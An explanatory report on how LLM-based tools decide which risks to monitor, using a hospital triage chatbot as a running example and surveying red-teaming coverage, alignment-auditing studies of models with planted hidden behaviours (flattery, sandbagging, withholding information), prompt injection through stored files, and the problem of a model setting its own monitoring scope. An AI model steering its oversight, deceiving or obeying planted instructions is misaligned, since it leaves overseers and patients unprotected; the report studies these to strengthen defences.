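Many scoping tools include worked examples in the prompt, and the choice of examples can change what a model treats as important. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with GER-Eval, in which models write their own rubrics and then apply them. Five models wrote criteria for four kinds of text, including news summaries, chatbot conversations and summaries of biomedical papers. The table gives the share of each model's distinct criteria that matched a human criterion.

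| Model | Task description only | With sample inputs | With good and bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 59% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 75% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 92% | 61% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67% | 77% | 65% |

Good and bad examples brought Llama's criteria closer to the human criteria and moved GPT-4o's further away. Each figure is based on only about twenty criteria, so one criterion can shift it by around five points, but several of the changes are much larger. Like precision, the measure counts how many of a model's criteria people shared, so it doesn't show how many human criteria the model missed.

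Examples helped more clearly in Dhole and Agichtein's study of medical rubrics, where the examples came from similar questions. They also found that a model trained on human rubrics closely reproduced their wording, but its rubrics were less useful for judging answers than those of a model shown relevant examples. A monitoring scope worded like an expert's may therefore not be as good as the expert's.

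The choice of model also affected the criteria. For chatbot conversations, GPT-4o's rubric included depth, creativity, humour and politeness, while Llama's included fluency and understanding of context. Only three of the nine criteria appeared under the same name in both rubrics. Scores based on either rubric were still fairly consistent from one model to another, so the difference may not have mattered much here.

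Siro and colleagues had several models score the same biomedical summaries with the same rubric, and the models agreed little. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 for none, was below 0.2 for every criterion, including accuracy and completeness. Similarly, two scoping agents could both select "inaccurate medical advice" as a risk to monitor for the triage chatbot, and detectors built on different models could then flag different answers. The models in the study date from 2024, and current ones may agree more on medical facts.

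A judge's verdict may also depend too much on the wording of a criterion and too little on the case being judged. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts from the rubric text alone, without the answer or the conversation. It did better than chance on medical and research questions, even after the researchers corrected for the imbalance between passes and fails. The judge could still be assessing answers properly, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. More answers would be expected to fail a criterion that demands an exact drug dose than one that asks for a polite tone, so the wording alone would help predict the verdict.

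The researchers therefore changed one element at a time. When they replaced an answer that met the criterion with one that violated it, the judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the judge changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. Another small model wrote the reversed versions, so some of the failures may come from faulty test items.

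A scoping agent with the same weakness would react to the name of a risk more than to the deployment. It would judge "privacy" or "discrimination" relevant to almost anything, and give the triage chatbot much the same scope as a spell-checker. GPT-OSS-120B showed some of this tendency in the LITMUS test, where it accepted between 27% and 46% of the risks that were supposed to be irrelevant. Such an agent would be very consistent across paraphrases and repeated runs, because it would hardly use the deployment description.

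## Can someone steer what the system chooses to monitor?

Wording and evidence can change a scope by accident, so anyone who controls them can also change it on purpose, perhaps without lying. A scoping agent's only information about a deployment is what it reads, and people with a stake in the result write much of that material.

### Who writes what the scoping agent reads

For the hospital's triage chatbot, a scoping agent could draw on four kinds of input.

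| Input | Who controls it | What they may gain from a shorter scope |
|---|---|---|
| Use-case description and questionnaire answers | The hospital's project team | Fewer alerts to handle and less work before launch |
| Suppliers' documents, such as model cards and security statements | The companies that sell the model and other components | A product that looks safer |
| Retrieved web pages | Anyone who publishes online | Often nothing, though vendors and researchers like to report success |
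| Reports from the monitored system, such as logs and alert counts | The team that runs the chatbot and, in part, the patients whose messages fill the logs | Better performance figures |

The toolmaker also has some influence, because it chooses the taxonomy, the default questions and any cap on the number of risks. Few users will think of these as choices.

The user's description usually has the most influence on what the system monitors. GAF-Guard, by Tirupathi and colleagues, derives the questionnaire answers, the risk list and the drift monitor from it. The same user reviews the results, so the review can catch the model's mistakes but doesn't prevent the user from steering the monitoring to suit their own interests.

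The drift monitor partly protects against an overly narrow description. If the hospital describes the chatbot as a booking assistant and patients send it their symptoms, the monitor should fire. In a test on software-development prompts, the best version classified 86% correctly. But it compares only topics, so it wouldn't detect that the description omits how ill the patients are or whether a nurse reads the advice.

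Suppliers' documents tend to be reassuring or contain little about risk. Only about 2% of the model cards that Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues examined described any risk substantively. It is harder to tell whose interests a web page serves, but *LITMUS* doesn't filter web pages for credibility by default, so a sales page can count as evidence alongside a journal article.

### Why the scope matters more than a single verdict

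LLM judges can be manipulated through the text they read. One hazard of LLM-based safety tools listed in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) is a tampered description that steers the analysis. Such manipulation has larger consequences when the judge is setting a scope than when it is checking one message.

Suppose the chatbot gives ten patients a day unsafe medication advice, and a detector catches nine of these answers. Someone who gets the scoping agent to leave out the whole category hides all nine every day, so that one decision causes about 1,600 missing alerts over six months. Getting the detector to misjudge an answer would hide only that answer. Changing the scope requires no access to the running chatbot, only to something the agent reads when it sets the scope.

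A wrong exclusion also looks normal. If 8 of a taxonomy's 24 categories are relevant, a perfect scoping agent excludes 16. An agent that wrongly excludes one more produces a list of 17, and the wrong entry looks like the others. When a detector passes an answer that recommends a lethal dose, any clinician who reads it can see the mistake. Whether a risk is relevant is more open to argument, so a reviewer who notices the exclusion may still accept it as a reasonable judgement.

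A system's choices about what to monitor are easier to protect from steering than its verdicts on individual messages, because there are far fewer of them. A careful reviewer can check 24 such choices in an afternoon but can't read 10,000 messages a day. The review helps only if the reviewer has information besides the input that shaped the choices and has no stake in keeping the list of monitored risks short.

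### A short list from a truthful description

People who aren't attackers can also steer the system through how they describe a product. The hospital's project team could write that the chatbot "helps patients organise information about their symptoms before they speak to a nurse", or that "patients use the chatbot, often at night, to decide whether they need to go to hospital". Both descriptions could be true of the same product, but under-triage is an obvious risk only in the second, because the first makes the chatbot sound like a form for recording symptoms.

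A team might choose the first sentence because it expects a shorter list or because that is how it thinks of the product, but the scope would be the same either way. A reviewer who only checks whether the description is accurate will approve it, so the reviewer also has to ask what it leaves out.

The hospital has reasons to want a complete scope, since a patient's death could bring a lawsuit and a scandal. But these consequences are uncertain and may come years later, whereas the team saves time and money immediately with fewer detectors to install, explain and staff. Patients bear most of the harm if the team gets the description wrong, and they usually have no say in it.

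Some people gain when the system monitors more risks, such as a vendor that charges for each detector or a compliance officer who expects blame for omissions but not for false alarms. Their influence is easier to notice than that of people who want the system to monitor fewer risks, because the extra monitoring produces false alerts.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

European law has a similar problem with companies that classify their own products. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk AI systems, and its Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, in areas such as education, law enforcement and border control. But the European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the classification rules, includes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider, meaning the company that puts the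 system on the market under its own name, can conclude that its own system meets this exception.

To use the exception, the provider has to show that at least one of four conditions applies:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
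- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system on the list that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

A company whose software marks exams could argue that the software only prepares a draft mark for a teacher, which sounds like preparatory work. If teachers accept nearly every draft, the software in effect decides the marks, even though the company's description is literally true.

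*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act but kept this exception. It also postponed the classification rules and main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Providers that use the exception will then have to document their assessment before launch, give it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The registration duty was in doubt during the negotiations, but the provisional deal restored it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

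The amendment shortened the registration form. Providers no longer have to submit a summary of their grounds for the exception or a list of the countries where they offer the system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*. They still have to describe the system's intended purpose and name the condition they rely on. Someone who looks up the exam software could therefore learn that the company considers the software's work preparatory, but not the company's reasons for thinking so.

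Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, a national authority with sufficient reason to think a system is high-risk can examine the provider's classification and order the provider to comply. If the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules, it faces a fine. However, an accurate but narrow description of the system may not give the authority a reason to examine it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address part of this weakness. Under the guidelines, providers assess their own systems based on the intended purpose they present in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude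 high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The comparison with a scoping agent is imperfect, because a company makes one legal classification under the Act, whereas a scoping agent makes many smaller decisions about detectors. In both cases, though, the party that describes the system often benefits if the description makes it look less risky. The Act provides for an outside authority and fines, but a hospital's scoping tool has no equivalent unless somebody arranges one.

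A scoping agent could easily copy the Commission's approach to marketing by comparing the use-case description with the brochure and user guide, then asking about any use that appears only in the brochure or guide. A company that wants a short list of risks has a reason to describe its product narrowly, but it also has a reason to advertise every possible use to attract customers.

### Provenance, separation and an independent author

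Tetteh and colleagues built defences into a tool that uses an LLM for hazard analysis, the study of how a system could cause harm. They applied the tool's method to the tool itself and derived rules from the hazards they found.

One of these rules concerns provenance, a record of where each result came from. For every run, the tool stores a hash of the system description, a short code that changes if the text does. It also stores hashes of each prompt and response, along with the model and its settings. An auditor can therefore tell if someone edited the description between two runs. By default, the log stores hashes of the text but not the text itself, so the auditor can't read an earlier version unless someone saved a copy.

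The record for a monitoring scope should also link each exclusion to the input that led to it. If the hospital later learns that a supplier's security statement was false, it can then find every category the agent left out because of that statement. But a record of where inputs came from can't show that an unaltered description was too narrow from the start.

Tetteh and colleagues also treat the system description as untrusted input, so that the model analyses it without following any instructions it contains. Telling the model to do this may not be enough. On 20 requests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, a set of 21 principles about how to carry out the analysis raised the tool's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding general principles and eight governance principles, one of which covers untrusted input, brought no significant further gain. This is weak evidence against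 the governance principles, because most of them concern matters such as logging, which the requests didn't test, and the score was already close to its maximum.

A stronger form of separation would limit the scoping agent to fixed fields, such as the type of user, the data involved and the actions the system can take. A separate program could extract these facts from the user's text. GAF-Guard's questionnaire does this only partly, because its risk-identification agent still receives the user's original text along with the answers. Fixed fields make it harder to slip in an instruction or a persuasive tone, but someone could still enter a false or incomplete fact.

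For that problem, the better defence is to have the description written by someone who doesn't benefit from a short list. At the hospital, this could be the patient-safety office instead of the project team. Its staff would have to ask the project team for technical facts, but they could decide how to describe the patients and the consequences of bad advice. They would still work for the hospital, so they would be only partly independent. If the stakes justify the expense, the hospital could also ask a patients' group for a second description and compare the two scopes.

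### Inputs that can add risks but never remove them

A stricter defence is to limit what untrusted input can do. It may add categories to the scope, but it may never remove any. If *B* is a baseline chosen using trusted information alone, and *U*<sub>1</sub> to *U*<sub>*n*</sub> are the sets of categories suggested by *n* untrusted inputs, then the scope is

*S* = *B* ∪ *U*<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *U*<sub>*n*</sub>

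Every category in the baseline *B* is also in the scope *S*, whatever the untrusted inputs contain, so scope recall can't fall below the baseline's recall. The formula guarantees this regardless of how well a model resists manipulation, but only if the hospital fixes the baseline before the scoping agent reads anything untrusted. If one model reads all the documents and then writes a list, a misleading document can affect the whole list, even if the prompt tells the model only to add categories.

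The rule can't add a risk that is missing from both the baseline and the suggestions, so its value depends on the baseline. But the information that would justify a short baseline usually comes from the deployer. If the hospital treats the project team's description as untrusted, it can't use that description to rule anything out. The baseline then has to be a standard list for medical chatbots, any categories the law requires, or the entire taxonomy.

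Some facts can still justify removing a category from monitoring because someone can check them independently. If the chatbot's configuration gives it no access to other software, the hospital can safely leave out faulty tool calls until that changes. The hospital can't confirm from a configuration file that patients will never mention suicide, so that category should stay.

The design also has to handle missing answers. Tetteh and colleagues' tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and for each slot the model must either describe a hazard or explain why none applies. When DeepSeek-V3 returned cut-off answers for eight slots, the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The tool logged this, but a scoping tool with the same default could switch off a detector because of a technical fault. Under the add-only rule, a failed answer would leave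 the baseline unchanged.

The rule causes more false alarms, because every untrusted source can add irrelevant categories and none can remove those that another adds. Suppose each untrusted source wrongly adds 27.5% of irrelevant categories, the rate for LITMUS with its positive wording. Suppose also the baseline contains none of the 16 irrelevant categories from the earlier example, each of which would add about 100 false alerts a day. If the sources err independently, *n* of them would add an expected 16 × (1 − 0.725<sup>*n*</sup>) irrelevant categories.

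| Untrusted sources (*n*) | Irrelevant categories added | Extra false alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 440 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 760 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 990 |

Real sources would probably share some mistakes, which would make the increase smaller. The rule stops outsiders from removing a detector directly, but they could still make it less useful by suggesting many irrelevant risks, in the hope that staff will start to ignore the alerts.

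The hospital could run the detectors for added categories on a random tenth of the traffic and keep full monitoring for the baseline. This would cut the 440 extra alerts a day to about 44, though the added detectors would also miss most of the harmful events in their categories. If a category produced real alerts, the hospital could then move it to full monitoring.

The hospital also needs a trusted way to remove categories, or the scope will only grow. A named person could do this after checking the evidence and recording a reason. The tool built by Tetteh and colleagues has a similar rule for exporting reports. If its checks find errors, it blocks the PDF and email versions until an engineer writes a justification, which it saves with the record of the run. A written reason gives a later reviewer something specific to challenge, though it doesn't make the decision right.

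## What does automated red-teaming show about gaps in coverage?

A scoping agent can overlook a risk even when every input is honest, because the list it chooses from or the instructions it follows direct it to other risks. Automated red-teaming, in which AI systems search for harmful or faulty behaviour in another AI system, has the same weakness, because a red-teaming system has to decide what to test and its results cover only what it tested. Researchers have studied gaps in red-teaming in more detail than gaps in monitoring scopes.

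### How a red-teaming system decides what to test

Some automated red-teaming systems use a fixed taxonomy of risks. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) divide the risks of AI agents into seven domains, such as privacy, tool misuse and access control. Their software generates 120 test scenarios for each domain from a basic description of an agent. The description could change the scenarios within a domain but couldn't add new domains, so the two agents they tried, a restaurant receptionist and a stock adviser, were tested on the same seven.

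The researchers checked that the scenarios within each domain varied enough, but this check can't show whether the seven domains were the right ones. They also ran the scenarios on a cautious baseline agent and replaced any that provoked no concerning response. This removes weak tests, but it also removes scenarios that the baseline agent handles well and another agent might not.

Petri, an open-source tool that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, works instead from seed instructions, which describe in plain language a situation or behaviour to investigate. An AI auditor turns each seed into a simulated conversation with the model under test, inventing users and tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. The auditor can improvise around a seed, but it is unlikely to create a situation that no seed suggests.

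A system can also search freely and keep whatever succeeds. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how much this narrows the search. Their system looks for weaknesses in six categories, including data leaks, misuse of tools and deliberate underperformance. It rewrites its prompts over many rounds and keeps those that expose a weakness or add something new. Coverage is

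coverage = *c* / *k*

where *k* is the number of categories and *c* the number in which at least one prompt scored above the detection threshold. The full system requires a coverage of at least 0.8 and a minimum level of variety among the prompts. The researchers removed one part at a time and ran each version on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model.

| Version | Weaknesses found | Categories covered |
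|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47 | 6 of 6 |
| No coverage requirement | 44 | 2 of 6 |
| No variety requirement | 39 | 4 of 6 |
| No curated starting prompts | 28 | 4 of 6 |

Without the coverage requirement, the system found nearly as many weaknesses, but all 44 were in two categories. A team that looked only at the total would have seen a drop of about 6% and missed that four categories had produced nothing. These figures come from one target model, and others may give different numbers. The cause is probably general, though. Once a system has found a type of prompt that works, the easiest way to score again is to write more prompts like it.

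### Threats that no public benchmark tests

Many teams rely on public benchmarks, fixed collections of tests that anyone can run on a model. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (May 2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues audited six benchmarks of attacks on language models. They had an LLM extract attacks from 932 research papers and built a taxonomy of 507 entries. They placed each entry in a grid of 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's possible aims: to bypass the model's safety training, hijack its tools, steal information or disrupt the service. The six columns are the layers of defence that an attack can get around.

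The six benchmarks together test at most 6 of the 24 cells. HarmBench covers four, two of them only partly, and all four are in the row for bypassing safety training. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test AI agents, both cover the same two other cells. The remaining three benchmarks add none. None of the six tests service disruption in any form, although one published attack makes a model produce 46 times as much text as normal. A hospital that ran all six on its triage chatbot would therefore not learn whether an attacker could make the chatbot unavailable.

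The 25% figure depends on counting cells. If we count entries instead, about 80% of the taxonomy lies in cells that at least one benchmark covers, because benchmark designers and other researchers have concentrated on the same attacks. Iyer and colleagues prefer the cell count, since the amount of research on a threat doesn't measure its importance. But counting cells gives a cell with 125 entries the same weight as a cell with one. Neither figure estimates how much real harm the benchmarks would miss.

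Five of the grid's cells are empty, including the one for theft of information through outside content that a model reads, which InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test for. That cell is probably empty because each entry can go in only one cell, and the researchers put most attacks of this type under tool hijacking. Anyone who planned tests from the taxonomy alone could still conclude that there was nothing to test there.

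Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that no paper in their collection mentioned 106 of the 507 entries, which they added by their own reasoning. In a spot check, the LLM had extracted 76 of 85 attacks, and the nine it missed were mostly lesser known. If it had failed to recognise a whole category, the audit would not reveal this. All four researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells red-teaming software and so has an interest in showing that public tests are incomplete. However, the empty rows and columns are easy to check against the benchmarks' documentation.

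The taxonomy also covers only attacks. It has no category for a chatbot that gives a patient bad advice without being attacked, so even a benchmark that filled all 24 cells would leave out under-triage.

### Full coverage of one's own list

Red-teaming systems often report their coverage, normally measured against their own taxonomy. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from October 2026 that tests AI agents that keep notes, settings and skills between tasks. It draws its tests from 108 pairings of nine risk categories with twelve attack strategies. Li and colleagues observe that an unguided test generator tends to return to a few familiar pairings, so their system counts its successes in each pairing and directs the generator towards the neglected ones.

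Within 500 successful attacks, AutoRedClaw had reached all nine categories and all twelve strategies, but not all 108 pairings of the two. It covered more than 95 pairings in tests where harmful instructions were already in the agent's stored files, and more than 65 in tests where the instructions first had to get into those files.

The guidance clearly spreads the tests out, but nine out of nine is a weak result by itself. The generator had the names of the nine categories from the start, and a category counts as covered after one success. Even if only 1% of successes fell in a category, 500 successes would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one from it (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The score would also still be nine out of nine if there were a tenth kind of risk that the list left out.

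The empty pairings are also hard to interpret, because AutoRedClaw keeps an attack only if it works on a test agent. A pairing may be empty because the generator never tried it, because the agent resisted every attempt, or because the pairing makes little sense.

An old list of attacks can give false reassurance. When Li and colleagues ran AgentDojo on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most 1% of the attacks succeeded. In AutoRedClaw's tests of whether outside content can plant harmful instructions in an agent's files, the rates were 65% and 62%. Part of the difference arises because the AutoRedClaw tests had already succeeded against a similar agent. But AgentDojo dates from 2024 and wasn't designed to test stored files, so its near-zero rate doesn't measure the risk from attacks that use them.

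In *StepSafe* (October 2026), Gu, Gao and colleagues looked at how common each category was, which is more informative than whether it appeared at all. They were training a monitor that checks an AI agent's actions one by one and steps in before harm occurs. Their existing training examples contained very few violations of some types, so they had GPT-5.6 write 512 more, each with a nearly identical harmless version. They aimed 184 of these at categories in their taxonomy that had few examples and the other 328 at mistakes the monitor had made.

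The share of cases in which an agent misreported or left out an important outcome grew 7.9-fold, and the share of failures in responding to incidents grew 3.2-fold. Both shares started small. A category that rises from 0.5% to 4%, for example, has grown eightfold but is still rare. Environmental harm and defective governing specifications (faulty rules given to the agent) stayed "essentially uncovered" even though the system was looking for gaps.

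How the researchers produced the cases may explain both gaps. GPT-5.6 wrote a policy for each case, and a GPT-5.6 reviewer accepted the case only if the agent broke that policy. A case where the agent causes harm by faithfully following a bad policy would not meet this condition. The cases came from twelve domains, such as finance, healthcare and public services, and few of these offer an obvious opportunity for ecological damage.

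The gap for faulty rules is especially relevant here, because an incomplete scope is a faulty rule of this kind.

### The most reliable tester may not explore most widely

Coverage also depends on which model does the testing. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models each test the same server 100 times. The server deliberately ran three services with known weaknesses. The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4 because its runs used a different randomness setting and provider outages cut 39 of them short.

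| Model | Runs that broke into all three services | Distinct strategies | Runs that read the exposed passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | 52 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 69 | 60 |

Gemini was the most reliable tester and used the fewest strategies. A strategy here is the order in which a run went through the phases of the test, so the count of 98 strategies doesn't measure how many kinds of weakness there were. The prompt named the phases and the software moved models on when they got stuck, and both affected the order.

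The last column is more direct evidence about coverage. Gemini listed the server's files in 85 runs but read the passwords stored there in only two. A team that chose its tester by success rate would have picked Gemini and would rarely have learned that the passwords were readable. All of these models are old, and a current one might be both reliable and thorough, but the two qualities still need separate measurements.

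### What the auditor was told to look for

Alignment auditing agents are red-teaming systems that search for unwanted tendencies in a model, such as deception or flattery. Anthropic has used one of them, Petri, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bloom, another Anthropic tool, generates its tests from seeds, as Petri does.

Petri's first release came with results from testing 14 models on 111 seeds, which Anthropic said were too few to explore many edge cases. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more, covering situations such as collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. People still come up with the seeds, and Anthropic says that most of the work goes into brainstorming a wide range of behaviours. The current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lets users run all of the built-in seeds or only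 some, and choosing a subset is very similar to a scoping step.

Anthropic warns against reading a model's scores as absolute values, because they also depend on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour being scored, "which is largely arbitrary". Suppose 10 of Petri's 181 seeds give a model a reason to deceive its user, and the model does so in half of them. Its average deception score would be about 3%. If 40 seeds gave it such a reason and it still deceived the user in half of them, its score would be about 11%.

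Including a seed for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is really tested. When Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, opportunities for misbehaviour came up later and among more everyday material. Several models then scored lower on unrequested drastic action. Anthropic thinks this is probably because some of them never noticed the opportunity.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how an auditor's starting material affects what it finds. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator question each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. In one version, the investigator could also read transcripts that Petri had produced from its default seeds.

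| Hidden behaviour | Success without Petri transcripts | Success with Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

For the first two behaviours together, the investigator succeeded 77 times without the transcripts and 78 times with them, though the transcripts changed which behaviour it found.

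Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this partly to the default seeds, which mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. The investigator also relied too heavily on the transcripts. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as that the model might be trying to preserve itself. The investigator almost never raised self-preservation on its own, and none of the 14 hidden behaviours involved it.

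Some behaviours appear only in a particular context. One group of models gave nothing but praise to users who said they were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator seldom found this with ordinary questions, but with a tool that suggested what kinds of user a model might expect, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another. A scoping agent has no such tool to suggest patients that the use-case description leaves out.

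### Do human red teams leave smaller gaps?

Automated red-teaming provides only thin evidence about gaps in coverage. Wei and colleagues gave three human experts the same number of queries as their automated system. The experts found 12 weaknesses and the system found 47. None of the experts' findings involved manipulating a model's visible reasoning, one of the six categories, but this could easily be chance. Only 5 of the system's findings were in that category, and if the experts' findings had followed the same distribution, the probability that all 12 fell outside it would be (42/47)¹², or about 26%.

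Sheshadri and colleagues mention two earlier exercises in which people audited models with planted behaviours. In one, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In the other, access to the models' conversations alone wasn't enough to identify those that were underperforming on purpose. Such exercises are hard to repeat because the participants know the answer afterwards. Like the AI investigator, the participants also know there is something to find, whereas a hospital reviewing its monitoring scope can't be sure there is.

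### From red-teaming to monitoring scopes

A claim of complete coverage means little without the list of risks it was measured against. A scoping agent that considers all 24 categories of a taxonomy has covered only that taxonomy, just as AutoRedClaw covered its nine categories. Coverage, like recall in threat modelling, depends on who wrote the list. AuditBench also suggests a risk in giving the agent background material. If a hospital gives its scoping agent last year's incident reports, the agent may become better at choosing similar risks and worse at thinking of others.

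Red-teamers have less reason than a scoping agent to leave things out, though, because testing an unlikely category takes computing time only once and causes no daily false alerts. A scoping agent that also has to keep its list short may therefore omit more than the gaps in red-teaming suggest.

The comparison fails most clearly when a search finds nothing. Suppose a red-teaming system runs 120 varied scenarios on one risk and the chatbot handles all of them safely. If the scenarios are a fair sample of situations involving that risk, the hospital can be 95% confident that the chatbot fails in fewer than 2.5% of them (1 − 0.05^(1/120)). The sample may be poor, and the chatbot may have missed the point of some scenarios, as some models did in Petri's, but the hospital can inspect the attempts. For a risk outside the monitoring scope, there are no attempts to inspect, and the same calculation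 allows any failure rate from 0% to 100%.

Monitoring has one advantage over red-teaming. It works on real conversations, so nobody has to imagine what a frightened patient might type, although this helps only with risks that have a detector.

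## What changes when the system that sets the scope is also the one being watched?

The gaps described so far come from the scoping agent's inputs, instructions and habits, and can occur whatever system it is setting the scope for. When the agent runs on the same model as the monitored system, the gaps may also be where monitoring is most needed, because the agent may overlook the same risks that the system handles badly.

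The hospital could set the scope of monitoring for its triage chatbot in three ways. It could use a separate model from a different company. It could use another instance of the chatbot's own model, in a session that shares no history with the patients' conversations. Or it could leave the decision to the chatbot itself, which would then both give advice and choose which checks to run on that advice. Buyers can't always tell which arrangement they have, since products from different companies may run on the same underlying model.

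### Checks that miss the same things

A blind spot is a risk that a model fails to recognise. Suppose a hospital's triage chatbot gives less urgent advice when a relative plays down the symptoms, because its model treats the relative's opinion as good evidence. If the hospital asks the same model what could go wrong with the chatbot, the model will probably not list this risk, since it would weigh the relative's opinion the same way.

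Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot mishandles a relevant risk and *q* the probability that the scope omits it. Both happen with probability

P(both) = *pq* + *ρ*√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)]

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two failures. It is 0 if they are independent and, when *p* and *q* are equal, 1 if they always occur together. The table applies this to 100 relevant risks, with *p* and *q* both 20%. It assumes that the 20 mishandled risks cause equal numbers of harmful events and the other 80 cause none.

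| Correlation (*ρ*) | Mishandled risks that the scope omits | Share of harmful events within the scope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 20 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Scope recall is 80% in every row, so the three scoping agents would score the same on a test against an answer key. With a correlation of 0.5, the scope covers the chatbot's failures no better than an independent scope that omits 60% of risks.

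The real correlation is unknown, but models from different companies do make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Having the same developer raised this agreement by only about two percentage points, or about seven in a larger set of 349 models. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A hospital that switches to another company's model may therefore remove only a small part of the overlap in mistakes.

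Some of this agreement may come from wrong answers that would also tempt people. The 60% figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average of 0.77. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research. But a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, so 0.77 isn't a reliable estimate for lists of risks.

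### Knowing a risk and acting on it

A model can mishandle a risk without being blind to it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested nine models using 328 records of AI agents doing something risky in simulated software. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they were important. Each record provided three tests:

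- In the knowledge test, the model read a short, general description of the situation and the action, and said whether it was risky.
- In the identification test, it judged the full record, including the user's instructions and everything the agent did.
- In the execution test, it took over just before the risky step and chose what to do next. It passed only if a language model gave its action the highest safety score.

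| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

Across all nine models, pass rates averaged 78.2% for identification and 13.3% for execution. The gap between the two was no smaller for more capable models. The knowledge scores are less impressive than they look, because every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In the *LITMUS* test, a plain model accepted more than a quarter of the risks that were supposed to be irrelevant.

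Choosing risks from a taxonomy most resembles the knowledge test, so a model that takes a risky action may still include that risk in a scope. But a scoping agent has to anticipate the action, which the knowledge test describes. A model that can identify deleting unchecked files as risky may not list that risk when given the description that an assistant "helps with computer maintenance".

A second instance of the same model can also be useful because of the gap between identifying a risk and acting on it. Tang and colleagues added a verifier that ran on the agent's own model and reviewed each proposed action, helped by a component that summarised the case in general terms. Averaged over eight models, the execution pass rate rose from 14% to 69%, compared with 45% for safety instructions alone. This suggests that the two instances did not share every blind spot.

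### Results for newer models

The models in that study are now old, and the strongest current ones take fewer risky actions. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-using agents on office tasks in which the danger became clear only when the agent combined facts from different screens. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page shows that the session uses a hot tub at 40 °C, and another shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

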